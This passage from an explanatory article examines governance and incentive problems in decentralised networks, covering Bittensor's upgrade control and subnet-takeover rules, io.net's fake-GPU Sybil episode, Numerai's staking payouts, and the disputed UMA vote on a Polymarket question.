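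Dare was therefore right that a few people can change the network without a vote. The documents don't show that Steeves controls the three keyholders. BSCN (2026) repeats a claim by an anonymous website that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from computers he controlled. Steeves disputed the site's allegations, and an anonymous, second-hand claim is weak evidence.

In a June essay, Steeves conceded much of the point, writing that Bittensor isn't decentralised in the way Bitcoin is and that he makes the core decisions with a small group of trusted engineers because AI moves too fast for votes. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises his argument, which compares this period with Bitcoin's early years under its founder. He expects to hand over control within about 18 months. BSCN notes that he had resigned as the foundation's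 chief executive in February but said daily development would continue as before.

Bittensor has designed a replacement, which Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must agree.
3. A group of up to 32 reviewers, made up of the 16 largest eligible stakers and the owners of 16 leading subnets, gets between 24 hours and two days to object.
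4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If 75% vote in favour, it takes effect at once.

The reviewers can stop a change but can't propose one, and not voting counts as consent. An earlier version, in the February roadmap, gave them more power. Either group of 16, the subnet owners or the large stakers, could cancel a change by a simple majority, so nine subnet owners were enough. In the newer version the two groups vote together, and cancelling a change takes 51% of the 32 votes, or 17. All 16 subnet owners could object and still fail to stop a change if no large staker joined them.

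The February version also let each group replace one member of the Triumvirate every six months. In the August version, a change to the Triumvirate's membership is a privileged change, so it needs the Triumvirate's approval first. The February document left some details open, and the design may change again. Bittensor's list of releases, which runs past October 2026, doesn't include the new system.

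### Taking a subnet from its owner

Bittensor did act quickly on another problem, that Dare could sell everything and still own the subnets. In TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*, Steeves explains that almost everything on the network could change except the owner's key, so an owner who left kept collecting 18% of a subnet's new tokens. His remedy lets other people take over a subnet by locking up its tokens for a long time, a commitment measured by what is called conviction.

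Conviction starts at zero and grows towards the number of tokens locked. With a permanent lock of M tokens, after t days it is about

M × (1 − e^(−t/43))

so it reaches 63% of M after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The owner's own locks count in full immediately. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes the first version of the rule, which took effect in July. Once a subnet was a year old and everyone's conviction together passed 10% of its outstanding tokens, ownership went to the account with the most.

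Under that version, an owner who locked tokens in self-defence unintentionally helped push the total over the 10% threshold. A later accounting change also accidentally made takeovers cheaper. In August, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) raised the threshold to 18% of eligible tokens, and the conviction credited to a single account must now exceed it.

Suppose a subnet has 1,000,000 eligible tokens and its owner has sold out and left. A challenger needs conviction of more than 180,000. Permanently locking exactly 180,000 tokens never quite produces enough conviction, but locking 250,000 does after about 55 days. Until then, the old owner still receives the owner's share. An owner who is still around can end the attempt on day 54 by locking 250,000 tokens, because the owner's locked tokens count at once.

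Bittensor calculated the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median was 3,915 TAO under the new rule, up from 1,765 TAO under the previous one. On 21 subnets, no one could buy enough tokens from the trading pool at any price. No challenger was ahead of the owner on any subnet, so the new rule hasn't yet had a real test.

The rule would help, slowly, after an exit like Covenant's, but would do less to prevent one. Owners who have locked their tokens can't quickly sell them all, and buyers can see when a lock starts to run down, but owners don't have to lock their tokens. The rule also leaves Dare's original complaint unresolved, since it came from the same keyholders. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in advance that takeovers would become possible only after a further sudo transaction enabled them.

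Bittensor chose 18% partly to match the owner's share of new tokens. Two months later it let owners raise their share to as much as 33%, so the two no longer match everywhere.

### When validators withhold everyone's pay

Subnet owners can also cheat without leaving. Bittensor's roadmap mentions owners who mine on their own subnets or collude with miners, and says validators have traditionally responded by burning the subnet's miner pay. Validators, rather than a contract, decide whether an owner is cheating, and each can set its own standard.

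The validator Crucible Labs published its standard for handling exploits in *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, which puts the burden of proof on whoever reports a problem. If the subnet's owner confirms the problem, Crucible expects the owner to close the subnet to new participants, which at the time stopped all pay to owners, miners and validators until a repair was ready. If the owner dismisses good evidence and carries on, Crucible withdraws its weights from the subnet.

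This removes the incentive to keep exploiting a known vulnerability, but honest miners lose their income too. It also depends on someone finding the vulnerability and publishing the evidence, which a miner profiting from it has good reason not to do.

The 67 subnets that burned nearly all their miners' pay in April 2026 can't all have been under investigation. Gaspar offers another reason for burning pay, that miners tend to sell what they earn. Under the rule then in force, selling lowered a subnet's share of new TAO, so a subnet could raise its income by paying its miners nothing. The rule that replaced it gives a smaller share of new TAO to subnets that withhold miners' pay. An outsider who sees a burn on the chain can't easily tell whether the owner is punishing a cheat or trying to raise the subnet's income.

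### Fake graphics processors on io.net

io.net is a marketplace, built around the Solana blockchain, for computing time on other people's graphics processors. In early 2024 it had promised rewards in a token that didn't exist yet, and people expected those who had connected machines to get a share. That gave them a reason to connect machines they didn't have.

io.net's explorer showed more than half a million nodes, and critics, including the investor Martin Shkreli, doubted that figure. In late April, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, published an account of a Sybil attack, which The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* and Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* covered. Shadid said that some people had sold virtual processors to others who wanted the rewards, and that someone had used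 leaked user IDs to make fake nodes appear on the explorer. After testing, io.net counted 120,000 nodes as verified.

According to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a Taiwanese report, about 1.8 million fake processors had tried to connect to io.net. io.net added a firewall and other security measures, and active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. The drop included many real machines whose owners had not yet restarted and updated their software, which they had to do before reconnecting. The update also coincided with io.net's recording of who qualified for its first round of rewards, so some honest suppliers were affected as well.

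io.net then found a more direct test. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* reports that it sent short, heavy jobs to machines it suspected and banned those that couldn't finish. This is close to the test that Douceur described, and it works well on a machine that doesn't exist. It works less well on one real processor registered under ten names, unless all ten get a job at the same time. It could also ban a genuine machine with a bad connection.

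Shadid's company was about to sell a token when he described io.net as the victim of an attack. Critics said simply that the advertised capacity didn't exist. Both can be true. Each fake device also raised the capacity figure that io.net published, and the company had little reason to check that figure while it was rising.

The fraud was easy to notice because of its size. If the cheaters had connected 5,000 fake processors among 120,000 real ones, the total would have looked normal and no outsider would have questioned it. io.net's own count of verified machines has the same weakness, since it can include fakes that passed the test.

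### Judges outside the chain

Numerai, a hedge fund, avoids most arguments about who judges by letting the stock market do it. It gives data scientists disguised financial data and collects their predictions, and they can stake its token, NMR, on their own work. After about a month of trading, Numerai compares the predictions with what share prices did. In the form the rule had by 2025, the payment was roughly

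stake × payout factor × score

with a cap of 5% of the stake per round in either direction. With 1,000 tokens staked, a factor of 0.5 and a score of 0.03, a participant gains 15 tokens. With a score of −0.03, Numerai destroys 15. The factor falls as the total amount staked rises, which keeps the bill under control.

Numerai participants gain nothing by opening extra accounts, because payment scales with stake. Copying was harder to discourage, since a good public model earned as much for the tenth person who submitted it as for the first. Over the years, Numerai changed the score so that part of it depends on how much a prediction adds to the combined prediction of all participants. This resembles Abernethy and Frongillo's idea of paying for improvement.

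Numerai scores predictions against a month of stock prices, so results are slow and noisy, and a good model can lose money for several rounds. Participants also have to trust Numerai to prepare the data and calculate the scores, which it does off-chain. Its fund lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024, and in 2025 JPMorgan's asset-management arm agreed to invest up to $500 million. Two years of returns are weak evidence of whether staking improved the predictions, because nobody ran the same fund without it.

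Most questions can't be settled by checking a market price. Polymarket, a betting site, has sent disputed outcomes to UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer and lose a little of their stake if they vote with the minority. In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No agreement had been signed, but UMA's token holders voted "yes". One holder cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes.

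Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but it refused refunds because it didn't regard the result as a market failure. Losing bettors called it manipulation, while UMA's defenders said a quarter of the votes can't decide an outcome alone. Both claims are consistent with the Bittensor calculation in the previous section, in which a large minority gets its way if the other voters are split or follow whoever looks likely to win. A voter who expects to lose stake for being in the minority has a reason to follow a large holder even when the holder is wrong.

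UMA's remedy came that August, when it restricted who could propose outcomes for Polymarket's questions to a list of approved accounts.
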